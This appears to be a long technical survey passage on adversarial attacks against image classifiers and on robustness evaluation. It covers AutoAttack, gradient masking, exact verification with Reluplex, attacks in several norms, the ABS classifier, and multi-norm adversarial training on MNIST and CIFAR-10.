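Attacks with restarts and careful settings had already exposed problems in a defence called adversarial logit pairing. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added a penalty to adversarial training for differences between the logits of a clean image and its attacked version. They reported that this raised accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also found that clean logit pairing, which makes the logits of pairs of unaltered images similar, was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

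Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested these methods with many PGD settings and many random restarts in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They concluded that clean logit pairing and a related method, logit squeezing, distort the loss around an image, which hinders gradient attacks without making the network more robust. PGD with default settings had therefore made these networks look more robust than they were. Adversarial logit pairing did not improve drastically on adversarial training alone.

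Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye also examined adversarial logit pairing in 2018. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) cites their work as evidence that even some forms of adversarial training can fail.

Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained a network on a version of ImageNet reduced to 32-by-32 pixels, then for five more epochs on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 57.4% under 20-step PGD with a limit of 8, and 57.2% with 100 steps. When Marius Mosbach attacked it with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts, its accuracy fell to 52.9%.

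Adding more steps had not revealed that the measurement was 4.5 points too high. Extra steps let a run climb further up one peak, but they do not help if a higher peak lies elsewhere. Some of the 4.5 points may be chance, because Mosbach used only 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. A later test of the network on all 10,000 images, with a different set of attacks, left it with 54.92% accuracy. By either measurement, it was clearly more robust than a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

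### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Other defences failed far more completely. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that seven defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, were vulnerable to new attacks. According to *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017), adversarial training with PGD was one of the strongest submitted defences in their tests.

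Breaking defences one at a time took expert work, and authors who tested their own networks often chose weak settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore proposed AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks on every network without any tuning. An image counts as defended only if all four fail:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size.
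- APGD on a rescaled margin loss, with 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces an error, again against each of nine wrong classes. It succeeds if that change is within the limit.
- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries. It uses the scores that the network returns but no gradients.

APGD begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed set. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. It halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. The early large steps explore the allowed set, and the later small steps search for higher loss near the best point. Croce and Hein tested 43 networks with three losses,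 and with each loss APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on at least 32 networks.

### Why the choice of loss matters

As the first section described, the cross-entropy gradient vanishes when a network is very confident. Croce and Hein showed how easily this can distort a test. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the predicted label stays the same. In the earlier example, with logits of 20, 2 and 1, dividing by ten gives 2, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of the first class falls to 76%, and PGD has a useful gradient again. On a network by Atzmon and colleagues, nearly all gradient entries were zero until Croce and Hein rescaled the logits.

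The margin loss does not vanish for confident networks, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein's rescaled version, the difference of logits ratio, removes this dependence. For a correctly classified image it is

```
−(z1 − z2) / (z1 − z3)
```

where z1, z2 and z3 are the three largest logits in order. For logits of 20, 2 and 1, this gives −18/19, or about −0.95, and dividing them all by ten gives the same value. The attack succeeds when the loss becomes positive. (Against one chosen wrong class, AutoAttack uses a slightly different formula with the same property.)

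Cross-entropy has another drawback, which remains even when its gradient is accurate. It depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the label depends on which class has the highest probability. Suppose an attacker can reach two images, and the network assigns these probabilities to three classes, the first of which is correct:

| Image | Correct class | Wrong class A | Wrong class B | Cross-entropy | Label |
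|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.92 | Correct |
| 2 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.80 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses image 1, which the network classifies correctly. The margin loss is negative for image 1 and positive for image 2, so an attacker who maximises it chooses image 2, which the network misclassifies.

With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss above ln 10, or 2.30, guarantees an error, and a loss below ln 2, or 0.69, guarantees a correct label. For losses between these values, the label may be right or wrong. Two peaks with the same cross-entropy may therefore have different labels, which also limits what can be concluded from the tightly clustered losses.

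Robey and colleagues take this as a reason to give the trainer and the attacker different objectives. On a misclassified image the correct class has a probability of at most 50%, so the loss is at least ln 2. The average loss divided by ln 2 is therefore an upper bound on the error rate, and a trainer who lowers the loss also lowers the highest possible error rate. But an attacker who raises this bound does not necessarily raise the error rate. They argue that the attacker should maximise the margin instead. The attacker's gain then no longer equals the trainer's loss, so training becomes a non-zero-sum game.

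The best loss depends on the network. Across 43 networks, APGD left an average accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with the rescaled version. On both challenge networks, however, plain PGD did slightly better with cross-entropy than with the margin loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) likewise finds that the margin loss is the most reliable on average but that no loss is reliable on its own. Switching between cross-entropy and a margin-type loss during a run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 to 1.39 points on average.

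### What AutoAttack did to published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, excluding defences with a random component. Accuracy under attack was lower than reported for all but one network, and more than 10 points lower for 13.

The table compares the 2017 network from the CIFAR-10 challenge with five other defences, from Wang and Zhang (2019), Mustafa and colleagues (2019), and the groups of Xiao, Chan and Pang (all 2020). The limit is 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale for every network except Xiao's, where it is 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 7.9.

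| Network | Clean | Reported robust | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, rescaled margin | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 challenge network | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
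| Mustafa and colleagues | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

The three gradient attacks agree to within half a percentage point on the 2017 network, and Square Attack is weaker, as expected without gradients. The attacks disagree much more on the other networks. Pang's network has 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% with the rescaled margin. On Xiao's network, FAB finds no errors beyond those the network already makes on clean images, while Square Attack lowers accuracy to 20.44%. A search without gradients should not beat gradient attacks by so much, so this is a clear sign of gradient masking. Someone who used only one of the four attacks could have badly misjudged the robustness of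 any of these five networks.

Of the 25 networks that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 at a limit of exactly 8, seven had higher reported robust accuracy than the 2017 network but were less accurate than it under AutoAttack. Adversarial training had looked outdated partly because other researchers had tested their own defences with attacks that were too weak. The networks that did improve on the 2017 network mostly used variations of adversarial training, some with additional data.

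Networks trained with one-step and free methods also lost a few points of robust accuracy but kept most of it. The one-step network of Wong and colleagues fell from a reported 46.06% to 43.21%, and the free-trained network of Shafahi and colleagues fell from 46.19% to 41.47%. A network trained with TRADES fell from 56.43% to 53.08%.

On the MNIST challenge network, AutoAttack left 88.50% accuracy. Square Attack, which is gradient-free, left 88.56% on its own, while both versions of APGD left 90.57%. Square Attack may have done better than APGD because the network's threshold filters hide some gradients from an attacker. Gradients are still useful, though, since the tuned PGD attack by Gowal and colleagues lowered accuracy to 88.21% with far more computation.

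Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, because a fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses specific to one defence. For example, RobustBench lists the MeanSparse network with 72.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the network reduced this to 68.94%. The adapted attack used APGD, with a smoother approximation in place of a step that gradients do not pass through well. The leaderboard therefore shows the lowest known accuracy alongside the AutoAttack result. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a way to select the combination of attacks automatically instead of by hand.

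### Proving that no attack can succeed

For a small network, a program can sometimes determine whether an adversarial example exists. Carlini and colleagues did this with Reluplex, which represents a network as a set of linear equations plus one condition for each ReLU. For any fixed choice of which ReLUs output zero, the network is linear, and a standard method can check whether any allowed change to the input produces a given wrong label.

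The difficulty is the number of possible combinations of ReLU states, which is 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, for a single layer of 24 ReLUs. Reluplex avoids checking most of them separately, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

Carlini and colleagues combined Reluplex with a binary search to find the smallest successful change. For a given size of change, Reluplex either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists within that distance. If a change of size 0.2 can cause the error but one of 0.1 cannot, the program tries 0.15 next, and continues until the two sizes are no more than 0.001 apart.

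One study trained a small MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units in the ordinary way, and another with the 2017 method. For ten test images and nine wrong labels per image, it used Reluplex to search for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would produce that label. Reluplex finished on 38 of the 90 cases for the ordinary network and 81 for the adversarially trained one. On the 35 cases it solved for both, the average smallest change was 0.039 for the ordinary network and 0.165, or 4.2 times as large, for the adversarially trained one.

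This proves that adversarial training increased the size of the smallest successful change, on average over these cases, and no future attack can overturn that result. It does not prove that the small network is robust at the 2017 limit of 0.3, since the average smallest change was only a little over half that size. In seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the smallest successful change, by an average of 12.8%. The 35 cases may be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that Reluplex could solve in time for both networks.

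In the same experiment, Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack found changes about 12% larger than necessary on average for the ordinary network, and about 11% larger for the adversarially trained one. If adversarial training had only made the gradients misleading, the second figure should have been much higher. Carlini and colleagues took these results as support for the conjecture that gradient attacks are close to the best possible.

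In many cases, however, the true smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the best one the attack found, a much larger gap than the average. If the attack finds a change of 0.17 and the true minimum is 0.12, a test at a limit of 0.15 would count a vulnerable image as safe. Random steps before the attack did not help much in these cases, but a small step towards the known best change was enough for the attack to find it. These missed changes are the isolated peaks that Mądry and colleagues had said might exist, although the network here was much smaller than theirs.

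Exact methods have since improved. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* mentions faster methods by Tjeng and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to a convolutional MNIST network, but that network's clean accuracy is only 94.98%, well below what ordinary networks reach on MNIST.

Networks can also be trained to make their robustness easier to prove. Croce and Hein tested one such MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues (2020), who had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at the full limit of 0.3. AutoAttack left 93.96%, so the true figure lies between these two numbers, and only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. For the 2017 challenge network, the best listed attack shows that robust accuracy is at most 88.00%, but there is no proof of how much lower it could be.

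## Attacks measured in other norms, and training against several norms

The attacks in the previous section all stayed within the ℓ∞ limit used in training. An attack limited in another norm can make changes that this limit forbids. On MNIST, for example, turning one black pixel white exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, though the change has an ℓ2 length of only 1. Changes within the ℓ∞ limit can have an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4.

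Even perfect robustness at the training limit of ε = 0.3 per pixel would therefore guarantee very little in the ℓ2 norm. It would cover every change with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.3, but a longer change could fall entirely on one pixel and exceed the training limit. Researchers usually test MNIST networks at ℓ2 limits of 1.5 or 2. With an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, an attacker can shift every pixel by about 0.05, which is within the training limit, but can also exceed it by shifting nine pixels by 0.5 each.

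### A claim about ℓ2 attacks and its correction

In an early version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network also resisted ℓ2 attacks, with "quite good accuracy" even at a limit of 4.5. An attack within this limit can turn 20 black pixels white, and they noted that changes of this size could confuse a person.

In the revised version, PGD with 100 steps still fails to fool the network at an ℓ2 distance of 4.5, but Mądry and colleagues think the network is unlikely to be so robust, because changes of this size can turn one digit into another. They conclude that its threshold filters probably keep PGD from finding changes that would fool it. They also added a decision-based attack with 2,000 steps, which showed the network to be much more vulnerable to ℓ2 changes than it had appeared under PGD, though still less vulnerable than an ordinary network.

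### Sparse changes built on other networks

Evidence against the early claim appeared within months. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the MNIST challenge network without using its gradients. They built adversarial examples against three ordinary networks at once and tried them on the challenge network. Their attack, EAD, looks for an image x' that minimises

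```
c · f(x') + β · ‖x' − x‖₁ + ‖x' − x‖₂²
```

where f is a margin loss and c sets its weight. The ℓ1 term charges the same price per unit however small a pixel's change is, so the attack leaves most pixels alone and changes a few by a lot. With β = 0, EAD becomes the ℓ2 attack of Carlini and Wagner. A further setting, κ, determines how far the wrong class must lead on the ordinary networks before the attack stops pushing. A larger lead makes the image more likely to fool another network, but requires a larger change.

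The table gives results for 1,000 test images when any wrong label counts as a success. The lengths are averages over the successful changes.

| Attack | κ | Success rate | ℓ1 length | ℓ2 length | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 10 | 4.9% | 23.2 | 1.70 | 0.42 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| EAD | 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD | 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
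| PGD, ε = 0.8 | – | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

With κ = 30, EAD fooled the network on nearly all of the images, using changes with an average ℓ2 length below 4.5. Some individual changes were probably longer, but the network is still unlikely to have good accuracy at a limit of 4.5. The result also suggests gradient masking, since white-box PGD had failed at the same limit.

Sharma and Chen argue that the ℓ∞ norm is a poor measure of how different two images look. EAD's changes are much less visible than PGD's at a similar ℓ∞ size, which is consistent with their lower ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. The comparison somewhat favors EAD, because PGD at ε = 0.8 can alter every pixel and its objective does not penalize visible changes. Sharma and Chen also set no fixed ℓ1 limit, so their results do not give the network's accuracy at any particular limit.

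Sharma and Chen trained the same architecture with a larger ℓ∞ limit to cover these large pixel changes. At ε = 0.3 the network reached 98.2% clean accuracy, but at 0.4 it reached only 11.35%. This is exactly the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the network had presumably learned to answer "1" every time. The small networks in the 2017 experiments had also learned to give a constant answer.

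### Attacks that use only the label

The attack that exposed the masking most clearly needs no gradients and no substitute network. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and repeats three steps:

1. Propose a small random move, combined with a small move towards the original image.
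2. Ask the network for a label, and keep the move only if the label is still wrong.
3. Adjust the step size according to how often recent moves succeeded.

The attack moves the image along the boundary between right and wrong labels, bringing it closer to the original. On standard image tasks, the changes the attack finds are about as small as those found by gradient attacks.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran this attack and many others on the challenge network. They added a decision-based attack for the ℓ0 norm, the Pointwise Attack. It sets random pixels to black or white until the network makes a mistake. It then restores the altered pixels one at a time wherever the network still makes a mistake without the change, until it cannot restore any more.

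The next table gives each network's accuracy in each norm under the most effective attack on each image. The number in brackets is the median size of the smallest successful change. The last two rows are the paper's own classifiers.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, limit 0.3 | ℓ2, limit 1.5 | ℓ0, limit 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9) |
| 2017 challenge network | 98.8% | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4) |
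| Ordinary, black-and-white input | 98.5% | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11) |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% (0.19) | 53% (1.5) | 34% (10) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% (0.23) | 80% (2.3) | 78% (22) |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% (0.44) | 39% (1.3) | 82% (36) |

ℓ∞ training gives only a small advantage in the ℓ2 norm. The median ℓ2 change is 1.4 for the challenge network and 1.1 for the ordinary one, whereas PGD had suggested a median above 5. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which just returns the label of the most similar training image, does better than both.

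ℓ∞ training makes the network less robust in the ℓ0 norm. Changing four pixels is enough to fool it on half of the images, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Even without an attacker, twelve randomly placed black or white pixels can reduce its accuracy to 56%, while the ordinary network keeps 91%. This is probably because black pixels always gave zero in the first layer during training, so the later layers were never trained to handle isolated white pixels in the background, and because the single-weight filters do not compare a pixel with its neighbours, which might have shown that it was noise.

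The network with black-and-white input rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues had observed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that rounding the input of an ordinary MNIST network gives ℓ∞ robustness similar to that of the 2017 method. Schott and colleagues agree that adversarial training performs "not much better" than rounding. This holds for the median change, 0.34 for both networks, but at the training limit of 0.3 the adversarially trained network is 24 percentage points more accurate.

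Rounding also shows how a defence can help in one norm and do harm in another. A black pixel raised to 0.3 still rounds to 0, so an ℓ∞ attacker gains nothing by raising it. An ℓ2 attacker can raise the same pixel to 0.5, which rounds to 1, so the network receives a fully white pixel for half the change otherwise needed. With an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, the attacker can flip nine pixels instead of two, and accuracy falls to 3%, below that of the ordinary network.

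### How the threshold filters mislead PGD

The threshold filters in the 2017 network have a similar weakness, but they also keep gradient attacks from finding it. All three filters output zero for any pixel below 0.3, so the gradient of the loss with respect to a black pixel is zero. ℓ2 PGD therefore uses its whole perturbation limit on the strokes of the digit and their grey edges.

Raising a single black pixel to 1 would give outputs of 0.42, 0.94 and 0.26 in the three filters. The first 0.3 of this increase has no effect and the rest has a large one, so a good ℓ2 attack concentrates on a few pixels and pushes each far past the threshold. PGD cannot find this kind of attack from the gradient at the original image.

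A random start does not solve the problem. A random change with an ℓ2 length of 2, spread over 784 pixels, shifts a typical pixel by about 0.07, so it will almost never lift a black pixel past 0.3. Estimating the gradient from small differences in the network's output also fails, because the output itself is flat there. The Boundary Attack avoids the flat region because it starts from an image in which some of the important pixels are already bright.

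Schott and colleagues tested the challenge network at an ℓ2 limit of 1.5. Its accuracy was 88% under an iterated gradient attack, with or without estimated gradients, and 37% under the Boundary Attack. Maini, Wong and Kolter found the same pattern in the MNIST networks they trained for *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. They tested on the first 1,000 test images and gave most attacks ten restarts. The table compares a network trained on ℓ∞ PGD with one trained on ℓ2 PGD.

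| Attack | Uses gradients | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 limit 2 | Yes | 68.8% | 69.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 limit 2 | Yes | 79.6% | 74.5% |
| Boundary Attack, ℓ2 limit 2 | No | 18.2% | 81.4% |
| Pointwise Attack, ℓ2 limit 2 | No | 40.6% | 95.1% |
| All ℓ2 attacks | – | 13.6% | 69.2% |
| PGD, ℓ1 limit 10 | Yes | 61.8% | 51.1% |
| Pointwise Attack, ℓ1 limit 10 | No | 5.3% | 83.3% |
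| All ℓ1 attacks | – | 4.2% | 43.4% |

The two networks look equally robust when tested only with ℓ2 PGD. On the ℓ2-trained network, PGD is the strongest attack and the label-only attacks are much weaker, as expected when gradients are reliable. On the ℓ∞-trained network, the label-only attacks are stronger than PGD. This difference is strong evidence that the earlier overestimate of robustness is explained by gradient masking rather than by the Boundary Attack being stronger in general.

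CIFAR-10 shows no such reversal. Maini and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on ℓ∞ PGD with a limit of 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, it kept 59.0% accuracy under PGD and 65.5% under the Boundary Attack. Under all ℓ2 attacks together it kept 57.3%, close to the 61.6% of a network trained on ℓ2 PGD. At an ℓ1 limit of 12, its accuracy fell to 16.0%. The ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is so small that separating dark pixels from bright ones cannot protect a network.

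### Classifying a digit by trying to draw it

The ABS networks in the table by Schott and colleagues use a method called analysis by synthesis. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which maps pixels directly to a label, ABS has a separate generator for each digit, trained only on images of that digit. It classifies an image according to which generator can best reproduce it.

Each generator is part of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. To classify an image x, ABS searches for the code z that gives each digit c its highest score:

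```
score(c) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]
```

G_c(z) is the image that the generator for digit c produces from the code z, σ is a constant, and the penalty is larger for codes that would be unusual for a real digit. The search tries 8,000 random codes per digit and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. ABS then picks the digit with the highest score. Binary ABS first rounds the pixels to 0 or 1 and also slightly rescales each digit's score.

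This design limits the effect of a small ℓ2 change. Ignoring the penalty, suppose the best drawing of the correct digit is at distance 3 from the image and the best drawing of any other digit is at distance 5. A change of length ε can increase the first distance to at most 3 + ε and reduce the second to no less than 5 − ε, so the label cannot change until ε reaches 1, half the difference between the two distances.

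With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed length of 0.69 for ABS and 0.60 for Binary ABS. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the best possible drawing. They consider this realistic because the latent space is small and smooth, but it is not proven. The best attacks on ABS needed a median length of 2.3, far above the guaranteed average.

ABS is the most robust classifier in the paper's table for ℓ2 changes, and ABS and Binary ABS are both far ahead for ℓ0 changes. But ABS keeps only 8% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and Binary ABS only 39% at an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, so neither resists attacks in all three norms at these limits. The adversarial examples for ABS often look like something between two digits, while those for the 2017 network look like the original digit with meaningless marks on it. Starting from noise, an optimiser can also produce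 unrecognisable images that ordinary and adversarially trained networks label with more than 90% confidence, but ABS gives no confident answer for such images.

The attack results call for some caution because the search inside ABS makes gradients hard to compute, which Schott and colleagues acknowledge may give their model an unfair advantage. To compensate, they estimated gradients numerically and designed an attack specifically for ABS, which moves the image step by step towards the best drawing of the most probable wrong digit. At an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, this attack was weaker than the Boundary Attack, leaving 85% accuracy compared with 83%.

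Maini and colleagues' later comparison reprints the original ABS accuracies instead of attacking the model again, so it is not an independent check. They point out that the original tests used no restarts, and treat 8% for ABS and 39% for Binary ABS as upper bounds on accuracy against all three norms together. ABS is also difficult to extend beyond digits. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 had only 54% accuracy on clean images.

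### Two ways to train against several attacks

A more direct remedy is to include the other norms in adversarial training. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two objectives for this. For every training image, both run a separate attack for each of n norms, which gives n changes δ_1, ..., δ_n. The objectives differ in how they combine the losses:

```
max:   minimise over θ:   E(x,y) [ max over k of L(θ, x + δ_k, y) ]
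avg:   minimise over θ:   E(x,y) [ (1/n) · sum over k of L(θ, x + δ_k, y) ]
```

If the three attacks on an image reach losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 3, the max objective uses only the attack with loss 3 for training, while the avg objective uses all three.

The two objectives correspond to two measures of robustness. One is the average of the error rates under the separate attacks. The other is the error rate against an attacker who may choose the most effective norm for each image, so an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. This second measure is more relevant to security. The corresponding accuracy, called accuracy against the union of the attacks, can never be higher than accuracy under the hardest single attack. Both objectives multiply the computation needed for the attack by about n.

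For the ℓ1 norm, Tramèr and Boneh also needed a better attack to train on. Plain PGD would alter only the pixel with the largest gradient at each step. Their attack, SLIDE, selects every pixel whose gradient is in the top few per cent, moves them all by the same amount, and projects the result back to the ℓ1 limit. Selecting the top 1% on MNIST means moving about eight pixels per step.

### Why robustness in two norms can conflict

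Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes can be mutually exclusive. They use an artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues, in which the first feature equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and 10,000 other features are each weakly correlated with the label.

As before, an ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.06 can reverse the lean of every weak feature but can hardly move the first feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can change the first feature from −1 to +1, which takes exactly 2. It can reverse only a small fraction of the weak features, because reversing all of them would take 10,000 × 0.06 = 600.

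The conflict follows from comparing two attacked examples:

- The true label is +1, and the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features. The first feature is +1 with a probability of 95%, and the weak features lean towards −1.
- The true label is −1, and the ℓ1 attacker reverses the first feature. The first feature is now +1 with a probability of 95%, and the weak features lean towards −1.

These two kinds of example have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels swapped, so the error rates under the two attacks must add up to at least 100%. Their average is therefore at least 50%, the error rate of a classifier that always answers +1.

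The theorem extends to other pairs of dual norms, ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, except for ℓ2, which is its own dual. Like the result on the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, it shows that a conflict can exist but not whether real images have one. Tramèr and Boneh say that the distributions in the theorem are much simpler than real data. People easily read a digit with faint noise everywhere or a few stray white pixels, so the conflict is probably avoidable on MNIST at moderate perturbation limits.

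An attacker could also mix norms, for example by using half of the ℓ∞ limit and half of the ℓ2 limit on the same image. This gains nothing against a linear classifier. In the two-pixel example from the first section, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 lowers the score by 0.9 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.3 lowers it by 0.67, so half of each lowers it by about 0.79, less than the ℓ∞ attack alone. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for any mixture of two ℓp norms, and for networks that are linear within both allowed sets. Their CIFAR-10 networks were also about as robust to mixtures as to the union. The result does not carry over to mixtures of pixel changes with rotations.

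### What the max and avg objectives achieved

The table gives the MNIST accuracies of Tramèr and Boneh for limits of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
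| Avg | 97.3% | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |

Schott and colleagues measured a small gain for the ℓ∞-trained network over an ordinary one at an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, but at a limit of 2 the network has no advantage. Training on all three norms raises accuracy against the union from 6.8% to about 50%, but the max network is 16 to 19 points less robust in each norm than a network trained for that norm alone.

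Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of this drop to gradient masking. Threshold filters give real protection against ℓ∞ attacks, but for ℓ1 and ℓ2 they only reduce the loss that gradient-based attacks can find. Learning these filters therefore lowers all three training losses. The max objective may make the masking worse. Once an attack stops finding high losses, its images are rarely the worst of the three, so training rarely uses them.

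Earlier work had blamed gradient masking on unusual defences or on weak training attacks such as FGSM, but here it arose from training on strong attacks with many steps. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that robustness on MNIST may require either training on gradient-free attacks, which would take a lot of computation, or defences with provable guarantees for several norms.

The results on CIFAR-10 are better. The limits are 4/255 in ℓ∞, half of the 2017 limit, and 2000/255, or about 7.8, in ℓ1.

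| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The max network is about five points less robust to ℓ∞ changes than the specialist and about four points less robust to ℓ1 changes. Training on ℓ1 changes alone gives considerable ℓ∞ robustness at this small limit, but ℓ∞ training gives little robustness to ℓ1 changes.

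### One attack that chooses a norm at every step

Maini and colleagues thought that running the attacks separately was part of the problem, because each attack ignores what the other norms allow. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single change and considers all of the norms at each step:

```
δ = 0
repeat T times:
    g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
    for each norm p in {∞, 2, 1}:
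        δ_p = δ + the step that g favours in norm p
        project δ_p to the limit for norm p
    δ = whichever δ_p gives the highest loss L(θ, x + δ_p, y)
train on x + δ
```

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps are the same as in ordinary PGD. The ℓ1 step changes the 5 to 20 pixels with the largest gradients, with the number chosen at random each time, which seemed to reduce gradient masking. The attack can switch between norms from step to step, but the final change always stays within at least one of the three limits. All three candidate steps use the same gradient, so MSD computes only one gradient per step, plus a forward pass to score each candidate, which takes less compute. Unlike standard PGD training, MSD starts from the original image.

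The next table gives their MNIST results at the same limits of 0.3, 2 and 10, using the larger set of attacks with restarts.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| ℓ2 only | 99.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 99.3% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Avg | 99.1% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Max | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
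| MSD | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

MSD is 16 points more robust to the union than the max objective. It comes close to the specialists for ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes but is 28 points below the specialist for ℓ∞ changes. This fits the idea that threshold filters are an unusually good defence against ℓ∞ changes to MNIST, and that a network must lose much of that defence to resist sparse changes.

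The max and avg networks were also hard to train. Maini and colleagues tried many combinations of step sizes, and only 10% of the max networks exceeded 40% accuracy against the union, while about 40% of the MSD networks exceeded 50%. Nearly all the networks exceeded 50% when tested on gradient attacks alone, and most of the drop came from the Pointwise Attack. They had to stop training after four epochs to get their best max network, because further training favoured ℓ∞ robustness and made the network vulnerable to decision-based attacks. For the best avg network, they raised the ℓ1 limit to 12 during training.

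These results and the earlier ones come from attacks of different strength. Under attacks chosen to match those of Tramèr and Boneh, without restarts, the same MSD network kept 65.2% accuracy against the union instead of 58.4%. The fair comparison with the earlier max network is therefore 65.2% to 52.4%. Both figures are probably too high, because Maini and colleagues found that restarts lowered accuracy by five to ten points across all of their networks.

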